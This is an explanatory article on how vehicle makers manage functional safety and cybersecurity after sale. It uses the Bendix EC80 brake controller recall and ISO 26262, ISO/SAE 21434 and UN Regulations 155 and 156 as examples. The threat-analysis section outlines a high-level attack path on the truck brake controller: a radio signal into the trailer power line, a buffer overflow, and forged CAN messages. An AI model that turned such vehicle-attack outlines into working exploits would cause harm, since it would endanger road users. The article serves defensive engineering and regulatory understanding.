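# Functional safety and cybersecurity management in the field monitoring of vehicles

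## Vehicle safety, vehicle cybersecurity and field monitoring

Functional safety and cybersecurity are the two branches of vehicle engineering that deal with harm done through a vehicle's electronics. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its standard is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. Cybersecurity is the sufficient protection of a vehicle's functions and components against deliberate attack, and its standard is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Both continue after a vehicle leaves the factory through field monitoring, in which manufacturers and their suppliers collect and assess information about vehicles in use. They look for dangerous malfunctions in safety monitoring and for weaknesses and attacks in cybersecurity monitoring. Because both disciplines work on the same software, a change made for one can undo work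 done for the other.

### The Bendix brake recall

The EC80, made by the American supplier Bendix, is a control unit (an embedded computer) that runs the anti-lock brakes, traction control and stability control of heavy trucks. It also receives messages from the trailer over the trailer's power wire, mainly so that a lamp in the cab can show a fault in the trailer's brakes.

According to Bendix's *24E086 Chronology*, the company began to receive a small but growing number of reports of anti-lock trouble in 2023, with no consistent symptoms. By September 2024 it had traced them to electrical noise. When the wire was noisy and the trailer's signal weak, the EC80 could process messages wrongly, set a fault or stop operating. Engineers then found a more serious problem in one configuration, where in extremely rare situations the unit might respond incorrectly to a stability event or an automated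 braking request before it shut down. Bendix decided on a recall in October. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2024), first put the number of units at 442,139. Justia's copy of the agency's data, *BENDIX EC80 ECU 9999* (2024), lists more part numbers and gives 744,246.

That account mentions no attacker. But Ben Gardiner, a researcher at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), compared the software before and after the recall. His 2026 conference abstract, *Project Update EC80*, reports that the update not only filtered noise but also removed code with flaws through which an attacker could crash the brake controller or run programs on it. Exploiting these flaws in a moving truck disabled the speedometer, the dynamic steering and the automatic gear shifting. Gardiner calls the recall "effectively a silent security patch". In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure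 Security Agency (CISA) published three vulnerabilities in the EC80. *Bendix Updates EC80 Brake ECU* (gHale, 2026) lists loss of the anti-lock function among their possible effects and gives the firmware versions that Bendix recommends as the remedy.

### Control units and in-vehicle networks

A modern vehicle can contain up to 150 networked computers (Grimm, 2026, *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*). Many communicate over CAN (Controller Area Network), a shared line from the 1980s on which every connected unit receives every message. CAN has no built-in way to check who sent a message. Vehicles increasingly use Ethernet as well, and gateways pass data between networks. One Mercedes design has at least 13 CAN buses and an Ethernet backbone.

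The arrangement saves wiring, but it can also connect the entertainment system to the brakes through a chain of networks. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes how researchers remotely entered the infotainment system of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 and interfered with driving functions. A year later, a team at the Chinese company Tencent remotely braked a moving Tesla (Fortune, 2016). Tesla had put a gateway between the car's central computer and its CAN bus, but the team replaced the gateway's software with its own, according to Electrek. In trucks, engineers had assumed that the tractor's brake controller was isolated from the trailer's power line, but Gardiner's work showed that it was not.

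### The hazard analysis

Safety work under ISO 26262 begins with an item, the system or combination of systems that implements a function of the vehicle. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, written for NHTSA, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) analyzed an ordinary hydraulic brake with anti-lock, traction and stability control. They examined how this item can malfunction and what hazards, or potential sources of harm, follow for the whole vehicle, including unintended deceleration.

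A hazard has no rating by itself. Braking without a command matters little in an empty car park and a great deal on a busy motorway, so the analysts pair each hazard with a driving situation and rate the resulting hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure (E), from E0 to E4, is the probability of being in the situation. It does not measure how often the component fails.
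- Controllability (C) runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the driver can hardly prevent the harm, if at all.

A look-up table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A (lowest) to D (highest) and sets how strict the safety work must be. S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, and lowering any rating by one step generally lowers the ASIL by one level. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The classes leave room for judgement, so two manufacturers may rate the same event differently.

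The analysts then write safety goals, which are top-level requirements that inherit the ASIL of the events they address. One goal could be "The vehicle shall not brake without a command." Another could be that the vehicle can brake sufficiently. In a dissertation on purely electromechanical brakes, Schrade concludes that the system must guarantee low decelerations with ASIL D. Each goal branches into more detailed requirements. Becker and colleagues derived eight goals and 198 functional safety requirements for a single brake system.

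Timing is a large part of such requirements. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The vehicle has to detect the fault and enter a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk, within this interval. If the interval is 200 milliseconds and detection takes 120, the vehicle has 80 milliseconds left to reach the safe state. Any new software that slows detection reduces this remaining time.

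When anti-lock brakes fail, the safe state is usually to switch the function off, light a warning lamp and leave the driver with ordinary braking. NMFTA expects roughly this of a failed EC80, along with loss of the speedometer and a reduced driving mode, and considers a complete failure to stop the truck a very remote possibility. The defect is more worrying just before shutdown, when the unit is still acting on the brakes and may do so incorrectly.

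### The threat analysis

In a threat analysis, engineers examine how someone could deliberately attack the same item. They list its assets (the things worth protecting) and the properties of each that an attack could compromise, such as integrity or availability. The EC80's software is an asset, and its integrity matters for braking. A damage scenario describes the adverse consequence for road users, such as a truck losing its anti-lock function. A threat scenario describes the cause, such as someone tampering with the controller's software through the trailer connection.

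An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that brings the threat scenario about. For the EC80, the description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-67560* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, and NMFTA's account of the trailer link suggest a path of this kind:

1. The attacker transmits a radio signal that couples into the power wire, which carries it as if it were a trailer message.
2. The crafted message overflows a buffer in the controller's memory.
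3. The attacker's code runs on the controller and puts false messages on the truck's CAN bus.

The analysts rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. They may base the rating on the expertise, equipment, knowledge and opportunity an attacker needs, or on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scale for software flaws. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-67560* (2026) uses the scoring system and describes the flaw as complex to exploit and exploitable only from an adjacent network, not directly across the internet. An attack requires no login and no action by the driver. The overall score is 7.5 out of 10.

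To determine the risk to road users, the analysts combine that feasibility score with the impact of each damage scenario, which they rate from negligible to severe based on safety, financial, operational and privacy harm. The resulting risk value ranges from 1 (minimal) to 5. In the method that Grimm follows, a severe impact gives a value of 5 if the attack is highly feasible and 3 if its feasibility is very low. The manufacturer can then remove the risk by changing the design, reduce it with a protective measure, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. If the manufacturer decides to reduce the risk, it sets a cybersecurity goal, the counterpart of a safety goal.

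### What each discipline collects after sale

Safety monitoring draws on many sources. In its investigation, Bendix used field reports, warranty data, call-centre logs, stored fault codes and a competitor's service bulletin about a similar problem. Regulators also use owner complaints; by an older count, NHTSA staff screen more than 30,000 a year. Such data are plentiful but often vague. Bendix found no stored EC80 fault code showing that the anti-lock system had stopped functioning, and other codes wrongly suggested that the truck was due for service.

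Cybersecurity monitoring relies more than safety monitoring on people who deliberately look for problems. Its sources include researchers' vulnerability reports, notices from suppliers, public databases, hacker forums and alerts from intrusion detection systems, which check a vehicle's network traffic for suspicious messages. An industry survey that Grimm cites found that vulnerability databases and suppliers were the main sources in 2024, and that the use of data from the vehicles themselves was growing slowly. A manufacturer may therefore learn of a problem before any vehicle shows a symptom. At that stage the problem may be only a weakness, which is a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. A weakness becomes a vulnerability if someone can exploit it as part of an attack path.

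The search for vulnerabilities also has to cover systems outside the vehicle. According to research described in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026), more than a third of the software vulnerabilities of connected cars stem from external apps, websites and cloud services.

Software problems can disturb a vehicle's braking with or without an attacker, and the results can look much alike to the owner. On 20 November 2026, CyberSec24's *Update Elecbrakes Trailer Brake Controllers Now* (2026) relayed a CISA warning that flaws in three trailer brake controllers could let an attacker take control of a trailer's brakes; the oldest model had no fix yet. Four days later came news of a recall of more than 80,000 Ram pickups, which *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software* (Gunn, 2026) attributes to a software defect in the anti-lock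 system.

### Over-the-air updates

Before manufacturers could update software over the air, a safety or cybersecurity finding usually meant a workshop visit. The Jeep demonstration led to a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles, for which Grimm cites an estimated cost of 600 million dollars. Fleets installed the EC80 remedy from maintenance laptops during 2025, rather than over the air.

*Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus*, by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, reports that Tesla released an over-the-air update in 2016, ten days after the lab submitted its research. The update also introduced code signing, a cryptographic check that lets the car install only Tesla's own software. Over-the-air updates can also fix safety defects, such as the brake software fault described in TechRadar's *General Motors issues recall for almost 70,000 EVs from Chevrolet and Cadillac*.

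Radio delivery shortens only the last step. Grimm notes that an update may still take months to develop, and owners may postpone or reject it. The radio connection also lets a manufacturer collect alerts and operating data from a whole fleet, but it gives attackers another interface to try.

### Accidental and deliberate causes

If an electronic component fails dangerously once in a hundred million operating hours, and a million vehicles each run for 300 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 300 million hours and about three such failures annually, scattered among unrelated vehicles. Barring ageing or a bad production batch, next year's figure will be similar. Grimm observes that a failure estimate that is correct today will most likely hold tomorrow, whereas an attacker may tomorrow discover a vulnerability in a component that everyone thought secure. The security risk can therefore rise without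 any change to the vehicles, and one published exploit can put every vehicle with the same software at risk at the same time.

Faulty software partly fits both of these pictures. It does not wear out, and every copy contains the defect from the first day, but failures stay rare only because the conditions that trigger them are rare. Bendix knew of 56 warranty cases that might be related to the EC80 problem, or about one for every 7,900 units in the first recall count. Trucks pulling two or three trailers were the most likely to have the necessary noise and weak signal. The exposure rating in the hazard analysis is of little help in judging the risk of an attack, because it describes how often a situation occurs in normal driving, and an attacker can choose the moment without waiting for noise.

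When the wireless weakness of the trailer link became public under a 2022 identifier, NMFTA judged effects on safety highly unlikely. It revised that assessment after the recall showed that random noise was enough to disturb a brake controller. However, the layout of the EC80's memory can differ between versions and configurations, so the same disturbance had different effects, or none, from truck to truck. An attacker would probably have to adapt the code to each version, and as of August 2026 there was no known exploit aimed at these flaws.

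### When nothing is broken

A vehicle can behave dangerously without a fault or an attack. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a design that is inadequate for the situations it meets or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, an emergency-braking system's camera may miss a pedestrian against a low sun even when every component is sound and the software does what its specification requires. An analysis of malfunctions under ISO 26262 would not reveal this problem.

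Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which the design falls short. They can improve the design, restrict the conditions under which the function may operate, and monitor those conditions on the road. The problem grows with automation because the system takes over responsibility from the driver. Grimm considers the joint assessment of insufficiencies, failures and security issues particularly important for highly automated vehicles, but so far underexplored.

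## What standards and regulations require of the two disciplines

ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448 all require work after sale, and UN regulations make part of that work legally mandatory. Most of the requirements concern only one discipline. The few rules that require the safety and cybersecurity teams to check each other's work leave most of the details to the manufacturer.

### Laws, standards and guidance

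UN regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, including the members of the European Union. The two most relevant here are UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates, which both entered into force in January 2021. New vehicle types have had to comply with Regulation 155 to receive type approval since July 2022, and all newly produced vehicles have had to comply since July 2024. Several manufacturers discontinued models as a result, according to Grimm.

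An ISO standard is not binding by itself. Manufacturers follow it because their contracts require it, or because it is the easiest way to convince an authority that they have done the required work. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that Regulation 155 corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434 and that ISO 24089 is the nearest standard to Regulation 156.

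In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, while informative annexes explain and give examples without adding requirements. Interpretation documents serve a similar purpose for the UN regulations. *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 156 on software update* (2021), listed by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that regulation's requirements and gives examples of acceptable evidence.

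| Document | Subject | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | Law where countries apply it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates | Law where countries apply it |
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Functional safety | Standard |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity | Standard |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Safety of the intended functionality | Standard |
| ISO 24089 (2023) | Software updates | Standard |
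| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Safety of automated driving | Technical specification |

Grimm's dissertation of 2026 still works with these editions of ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434.

### The duty to communicate

Part 2 of ISO 26262, on safety management, requires an organisation to set up and maintain communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity. As Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOMSAC*, ISO/SAE 21434 likewise requires an organisation to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, such as functional safety, and establish channels to them.

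These are full requirements, but they mandate only that a channel exist between the teams. They do not specify what the teams must send through it, how soon they must send it, or who decides when one team needs a fix that the other considers unacceptable. A manufacturer could arguably satisfy the wording with a regular meeting.

An informative annex to Part 2 adds suggestions, for example that the safety team pass on the hazards it has found so that the cybersecurity team can look for attacks that would cause them. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, whose Austrian research institute belonged to the task group that developed the annex, wrote about it while ISO was still drafting the 2018 edition. They describe its aim as preparing for a workflow with shared phases. Because the annex was published three years before ISO/SAE 21434, its advice could not be tied to that standard's steps and documents.

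Some evidence suggests that advice of this kind had little effect at first. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of European automotive organisations, most of which did not actively consider how safety and cybersecurity requirements depend on each other. Respondents also had trouble with traceability and change management. The survey predates ISO/SAE 21434, so it cannot show whether the reciprocal duty has helped.

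Sabaliauskaite and colleagues propose three fixed meetings in the concept phase as one way to use the channel. At the first, the developers, the safety team and the cybersecurity team agree on roles and applicable regulations. At the second, they compare their goals in a matrix and mark each pair as supporting or conflicting. For example, a cybersecurity goal that the brake controller accept no forged messages supports the safety goal of preventing unwanted braking, but may conflict with the goal of braking sufficiently if the check takes too long. At the third, the teams repeat the comparison for detailed requirements and protective measures. The proposal is worked out only for the concept and development phases, so a manufacturer would have to adapt it for findings from the field.

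During design, the standards make it easier to pass information from safety to cybersecurity than the other way. ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to rate the safety harm of each damage scenario, and the hazard analysis of the same item already describes much of that harm. ISO 26262 has no matching step for adding attacks to the hazard analysis, because it covers malfunctions. Grimm describes proposals to bring the two analyses closer. One would treat every item with an ASIL as relevant to cybersecurity, and another would list the safety goals among the assets in the threat analysis.

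### Functional safety after production

Part 7 of ISO 26262 covers production, operation, service and decommissioning. Its field monitoring duty requires a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on possible safety incidents and to act where necessary. The standard does not specify which data to use, so the warranty claims, call-centre logs and fault codes that Bendix used would all qualify.

Part 2 also requires a process for safety anomalies, which are conditions that deviate from expectations and can lead to harm. The organisation has to tell the people responsible about each anomaly and manage it until it is resolved. A vulnerability like those in the EC80 could fit this definition. But the definition does not mention attacks, so whether cybersecurity findings enter this process depends on how the manufacturer reads it.

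Once someone wants to change the product, Part 8 applies. Its change management process has roughly these steps:

1. Someone files a change request that describes the change, the reason for it and the version concerned.
2. Engineers carry out a change impact analysis. They work out which documents, software and connected systems the change affects, and whether it could affect functional safety.
3. Authorised people, including those responsible for safety, accept, reject or postpone the request.
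4. If they accept it, the team returns to the applicable phase of the safety lifecycle and carries out the later phases again.
5. If the change affects safety-related functions, the team updates the functional safety assessment and the relevant reviews before release.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 provides a process for re-establishing safety after an update. For example, if engineers want a brake controller to discard noisy trailer messages, they must examine whether the filter also discards genuine messages, whether the warning lamp still works and whether the controller still meets its timing requirements. They must then repeat the affected tests. A security patch to the same controller needs the same treatment, because the process applies regardless of where the request for a change comes from.

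The claim is stronger when a safety case weakens without any change to the product. For example, a researcher might show that the trailer connection is not isolated from the brakes. This disproves an assumption behind the original release, but the software has not changed, so there is no change request to analyse. The finding can still reach the safety team through field monitoring, the anomaly process or the communication channel, but ISO 26262 does not specify a newly discovered vulnerability as a reason to reopen the hazard analysis.

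The change impact analysis lets a team repeat only the work that the change affects, but Part 8 has no faster process for a fix that is urgent because attackers already know of the flaw.

### From a report to a fix under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the cybersecurity work in more detail. Clause 8 describes continual activities, which apply during development as well as after sale, because a newly discovered weakness may also affect products that are not yet finished. Clause 13 covers operations and maintenance. Together they form a chain:

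- **Monitoring.** The manufacturer selects its sources and defines triggers, such as keywords, that pick out relevant information. For a maker of brake controllers, a keyword could be the name of the trailer communication protocol. Information that proves relevant to an item or component becomes a cybersecurity event.
- **Event evaluation.** Analysts determine whether the event reveals a weakness, such as code that copies a message into memory without checking its length.
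- **Vulnerability analysis.** They examine whether the weakness is also a vulnerability and, if so, assess its risk.
- **Vulnerability management.** The manufacturer chooses countermeasures according to the risk, or accepts what remains of it.
- **Incident response.** For each incident, the manufacturer writes a plan that assigns the remedial actions and the responsibility for them. The plan also states how to measure progress and when to close the case.
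- **Updates.** The development of an update has to conform to ISO/SAE 21434, just as the original development did.

To evaluate an event, analysts need the design-phase item definition or cybersecurity specifications, which describe what the system contains and how its makers meant to protect it. Developers must also hand over cybersecurity requirements for the post-development phase. The manufacturer must keep configuration information until cybersecurity support ends, because it is needed to identify which trucks contain a vulnerable software version.

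Grimm's process diagram omits the hazard analysis and the safety goals from its inputs. An analyst who wants to know what happens if a brake controller restarts at speed can consult the impact ratings in the old threat analysis or ask the safety team. Those ratings cover only the damage scenarios that someone thought of during design.

The organisation must also learn from experience as part of its cybersecurity culture, and event evaluation can lead to new threat scenarios. Every incident response plan must include a procedure for recording new cybersecurity information and a plan for communicating with relevant internal and external parties. The safety team is an obvious internal party to include, although the standard's description of the plan does not name it.

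Under clause 7, a customer and a supplier sign a cybersecurity interface agreement that divides the responsibilities between them. For a brake controller, the agreement could state how quickly the supplier must pass on a vulnerability report. Grimm notes that using such agreements to exchange information about incidents during operation is still a subject of research.

### Gaps in incident handling

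In 2023, Grimm and four colleagues published a gap analysis comparing ISO/SAE 21434 with three guides to incident handling in ordinary IT: the US guide NIST SP 800-61, ISO/IEC 27035, and an older guide from Carnegie Mellon University. One of the colleagues, Lautenbach (2025), includes the analysis in the dissertation *Automotive Cybersecurity*.

Their main criticism is that ISO/SAE 21434 leads to incident response only through vulnerability management. This order suits a flaw that a researcher has reported and nobody has exploited, but it suits an attack in progress much less well. If hundreds of trucks lost their anti-lock function within an hour and nobody knew why, limiting the damage would be more urgent than finding the vulnerability, but the standard's process starts with the vulnerability.

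The IT guides divide the response into three stages: containment stops an attack from spreading, eradication removes its cause, and recovery restores normal operation. Responders check whether their measures have worked and repeat the steps if not. ISO/SAE 21434 defines none of these stages and has no such loop. It also lacks a preparation step, so developers receive little guidance on what a response team will need from them later. The remedies it provides for are an update or a configuration change, and either must go through a full development process. Grimm and colleagues conclude that the standard does not ensure a fast enough response.

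They also found the standard inconsistent, because vulnerability management is supposed to determine the remedial actions in the incident response plan, but incident response may proceed independently of the threat analysis that vulnerability management is based on.

Some of the gaps are in vocabulary. In IT, triage means ranking incidents so that the worst receive attention first, while in ISO/SAE 21434 it means filtering information by triggers. An incident in IT is an event that violates security, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 defines it as a situation in the field that can involve the exploitation of a vulnerability. The people who look after a company's servers and the people who look after the vehicles need to mean the same thing by "incident", because many attacks on vehicles begin in the company's IT. Telematics and application servers accounted for 43 percent of the attack vectors in the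 incidents of 2023, according to figures from the company Upstream Security that Grimm cites.

The standard also does not specify when to revise attack paths or damage scenarios, although it notes that event evaluation can lead to updated threat scenarios. A vulnerability that a supplier finds in its own part may make other components easier to attack, but the standard does not specify how the supplier should pass this information on in a form that the manufacturer can add to its own analysis. It does not require designers to specify what a vehicle should monitor, so the vehicle may have no sensor that could reveal a serious risk.

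The comparison covers only documents, not how well companies handle incidents in practice, and many surely have procedures that go beyond the standard. The IT guides also have weaknesses. Grimm and colleagues call two of them vague, and none addresses physical safety. NIST SP 800-61, for example, lists shutting down a system as a containment measure, which could be disastrous for a brake controller on a motorway. ISO/SAE 21434 at least addresses physical harm, and its binding requirements give auditors something definite to check.

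### UN Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets cybersecurity requirements for cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles and trailers with at least one control unit. This version took effect in January 2025. A manufacturer must first show that it has a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes and responsibilities for dealing with cyber risks. The approval authority certifies this system for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the authority then checks documents and tests a vehicle.

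After sale, the manufacturer has to:

- keep its risk assessment current;
- monitor continually for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, including in vehicles that already have owners;
- mitigate those that require a response "within a reasonable timeframe";
- report at least once a year on the results, including new attacks and whether the existing measures are still effective.

The monitoring must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. The vehicle must support this monitoring and provide data for forensic analysis, which reconstructs an attack after the event. A reasonable timeframe is not defined in days or weeks. If the authority finds the reports or the response insufficient, it can withdraw the certificate, which puts the approvals of the vehicle types that depend on it at risk.

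Older designs receive some leniency. For cars, trucks and trailers first approved before July 2024, a manufacturer may show that the type could not have been developed under such a management system and that the manufacturer still considered cybersecurity adequately. It may also do the risk assessment retrospectively. A field team may therefore inherit a threat analysis written after the design was finished, by people who never spoke to the original designers.

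Regulation 155 addresses safety in a few places. Its annex on threats lists the possible attack impacts that the threat analysis must consider, starting with effects on the vehicle's safe operation. The regulation may not restrict the requirements of other UN regulations, so a manufacturer cannot use a cybersecurity measure to justify inadequate brakes. Approval authorities need staff who know automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples. The manufacturer must also notify the authority of every modification that affects the type's cybersecurity performance. This includes a safety fix that weakens a protective measure, but the manufacturer can report it only if someone notices the effect. No paragraph requires the manufacturer to reopen the hazard analysis after it finds a vulnerability.

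It can be unclear which authority should receive the reports, because one may certify the management system while another approves the vehicle. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority do both, partly to clarify the reporting obligations. The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs also lists a UK paper from April that warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities. It suggested letting them continue to do so for now and improving the exchange of information.

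It is also uncertain how long the duties can be enforced. The management system must cover the period after production, which lasts until no vehicle of the type is in operation. In the same month, Germany requested guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production stops. It also asked what happens to vehicle safety if the manufacturer ceases operations.

### UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089

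Fixes from either discipline usually reach the vehicle as software, and when they do, both teams come under UN Regulation 156, which requires a certified management system for software updates. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the version published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects a type approval. An update may make entries in the approval documents out of date, change the vehicle so that earlier test results no longer cover it, or modify a function in a way that affects the approval.

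For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect and which of those have type approval. The record must also state whether the update affects the approved systems' compliance and whether the manufacturer sought a new approval. Finally, the manufacturer must record confirmation that the update will be conducted "safely and securely" and that it has passed verification and validation. These last two entries directly concern both functional safety and cybersecurity.

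These records come closer to a joint check than anything in Regulation 155, but they mainly cover approved systems and the act of updating. An update could leave every approved value unchanged and still slow fault detection. In the earlier example, the vehicle had 80 milliseconds left to reach the safe state. If a new security check adds 50 milliseconds to detection, only 30 remain, and an approval test may not reveal the delay. The manufacturer has to find such an effect through its own verification, for which ISO 26262 provides the stricter rules.

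Regulation 156 also protects people during installation. If installing an over-the-air update while driving would be unsafe, the manufacturer has to prevent the vehicle from being driven until installation is complete. It also has to tell the user what the update is for, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable in the meantime. If the update fails, the vehicle must reach a safe state, for example by restoring the previous software or deactivating functions, as Grimm explains. Restoring the previous software is safe in the sense of ISO 26262 if that version worked properly, but after a failed security update it also restores the vulnerability that the update was meant to fix.

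ISO 24089 sets out basic procedures for developing safe software updates and assembling update packages, which contain the software and its associated data. A manufacturer relies on its verification methods to show that a particular security fix is safe.

A new series of amendments to Regulation 156 may require manufacturers to alter their management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (September 2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists titles including an action plan for implementation problems and Japanese questions about the RXSWIN, a number that identifies the software relevant to a type approval.

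Another proposal from 2026 would add software provisions to a series of UN regulations, including the two on braking. It would let a manufacturer obtain separate approvals for the software of new vehicles and of vehicles already on the road. It would also make clear that a manufacturer can extend an old approval to update registered vehicles after production has ended. Manufacturers will need both options to keep fixing brake software for the life of a truck.

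### Driver assistance and automated driving

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase. The manufacturer plans field monitoring before release and then looks for hazards, triggering conditions and changes in the environment that the original analysis missed, such as new road markings that confuse a camera. If the risk has become unreasonable, the manufacturer can use the same remedies as during design. In principle, this monitoring produces a third stream of field findings, with its own analysis and fixes.

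ISO/TS 5083 brings the streams closer together for self-driving vehicles. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overarching framework that extends ISO 26262 to cases where no driver is ready to take over, and that incorporates the principles of ISO 21448. But ISO/TS 5083 still treats safety monitoring and cybersecurity monitoring as separate parts, and as a technical specification it has less standing than a full international standard.

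UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist the driver with steering and speed, requires the manufacturer to report yearly on the system's operation until production ends. The manufacturer must also demonstrate its safety management system to the approval authority every three years. Regulation 155 requires a separate yearly report on cybersecurity. If drivers report erratic steering assistance and nobody yet knows whether a defect or an attack is the cause, the same events may belong in both yearly reports.

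Sabaliauskaite and colleagues note that Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to consider cyberattacks that affect vehicle safety. For automated driving more generally, the UK proposed in December 2021 to address cybersecurity as part of in-service monitoring and reporting, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. In April 2026, the UN task force on cybersecurity and software updates was reviewing the corresponding requirements in the global rules for automated driving.

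At the same session, the UK raised a risk involving a new kind of participant, the company that operates a fleet of automated taxis. The operator may be able to end automated driving remotely, and attackers who take over its computers could send the same command. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but an operator is a customer. The UK therefore proposed that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum protection their workstations need.

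### China and the United States

China has two mandatory national standards that correspond to the UN regulations: GB 44495 for vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 for software updates. They have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 2028. As in the UN system, cybersecurity and software updates each have their own rule, and functional safety is separate from both. In May 2026, two Chinese organisations reported the status of a national standard for vehicle data security to the UN working party.

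The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which is devoted to cybersecurity, and NHTSA's cybersecurity recommendations are voluntary. Recall law imposes the strongest duty. A manufacturer that determines that its product has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, whether noise or an attacker triggers the defect. Hacking alone led to the Jeep recall, while the EC80 recall dealt only with noise and the EC80's vulnerabilities became public separately.

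### Required, recommended and absent cross-checks

The table covers ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulations 155 and 156. "Recommended" includes informative guidance, and "absent" means none of the four documents requires the check separately.

| Cross-check | Status | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain a channel between the safety and cybersecurity teams | Required | Both ISO standards; content and timing are open |
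| Consider harm to people in the threat analysis | Required | ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 |
| Use the hazard analysis to look for attacks | Recommended | Informative annex to ISO 26262 |
| Examine repair and field data for signs of an attack | Recommended | ISO/SAE 21434 suggests such data as a monitoring source |
| Tell the safety team about each new vulnerability that could affect safety | Absent | Only the general channel and the anomaly process apply |
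| Update the threat analysis after a field finding | Required | Regulation 155; ISO/SAE 21434 gives little procedure |
| Reopen the hazard analysis after a new vulnerability | Absent | ISO 26262 requires renewed analysis when the product changes |
| Analyse how a security fix affects functional safety | Required | ISO 26262, Part 8, for safety-related items |
| Analyse how a safety fix affects cybersecurity | Required | ISO/SAE 21434, clause 13, for the development of updates |
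| Assess how an update affects type-approved systems | Required | Regulation 156 |
| Reach a safe state if an update fails | Required | Regulation 156; the old vulnerability may return |
| Have both teams approve an interim response | Absent | ISO/SAE 21434 does not define containment |
| Report safety and cybersecurity findings together | Absent | Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity only |

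## Telling a fault from an attack in field data

A field report usually describes a symptom, such as missing messages, an implausible sensor value or a control unit that restarts. The manufacturer has to work out whether a defect, an inadequate design or an attack caused it, because different teams handle each cause. The symptom alone is often not enough to identify the cause.

### One symptom, several possible causes

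| Symptom | Defect | Inadequate design | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected messages stop | A damaged wire causes transmission errors | The network has too little capacity for a rare combination of functions | Someone provokes transmission errors |
| A sensor value is implausible | The sensor's electronics fail | A radar mistakes the reflection from a metal bridge for an obstacle | Someone sends false values under the sensor's message identifier |
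| A control unit restarts | Its supply voltage drops | Its software cannot cope with an unusually crowded junction | A crafted message overflows a buffer |

A control unit on a CAN bus disconnects itself when it counts too many transmission errors, which either corrosion or an attacker can cause. Because most CAN messages go out at fixed intervals, the rest of the network can detect that the unit's messages have stopped, but not why.

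If only the warranty department handles an attack, a workshop may replace the control unit and discard the memory that holds traces of the intrusion. The vulnerability remains in every other vehicle with the same software. A defect handled only by the security team may leave drivers exposed to the hazard for days while analysts look for an intruder.

Some findings concern both teams. An engineer who closed the EC80 case after finding the electrical noise would have correctly identified the cause of the warranty claims but missed the vulnerability. Grimm therefore defines a cybersecurity incident broadly, as any occurrence that violates product cybersecurity, product safety or the organisation's security policy, whether or not anyone intended harm.

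### Detection and filtering in the vehicle

Suppose a truck has adaptive headlights, which dim the high beam for other traffic, and their software stops running at night. The lights stay as they were, so if the high beam was on, it blinds oncoming drivers.

Grimm describes a monitoring system that could report such an event to an analyst. Detectors in the truck monitor the network traffic, individual computers, applications and network services. A status service would report that the headlight program had ended, and an intrusion detection system might report an unfamiliar program on one of the computers. Many intrusion detection systems for CAN look for signals that deviate from normal behaviour, but either a worn sensor or a forged message can cause such a deviation. Grimm considers the update manager the most vital source among the network services. It can report diagnostic sessions, failed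 logins, software changes and stored fault codes, so its data may point to either an attack or a defect.

The truck also records its driving context: weather and light, road type and region, nearby road users, the time, and its own status, including any update in progress. Most of these categories come from ISO 34503 and ISO 34504, two standards for automated driving, so that the safety and cybersecurity teams can describe a situation in the same terms. The truck sends only a summary, at regular intervals and at moments such as start-up or a diagnostic session, because sending every signal by radio would be too expensive. Even a summary can help narrow down the cause of a restart, for example, because analysts would expect one during a workshop update but not at motorway speed with no update in progress.

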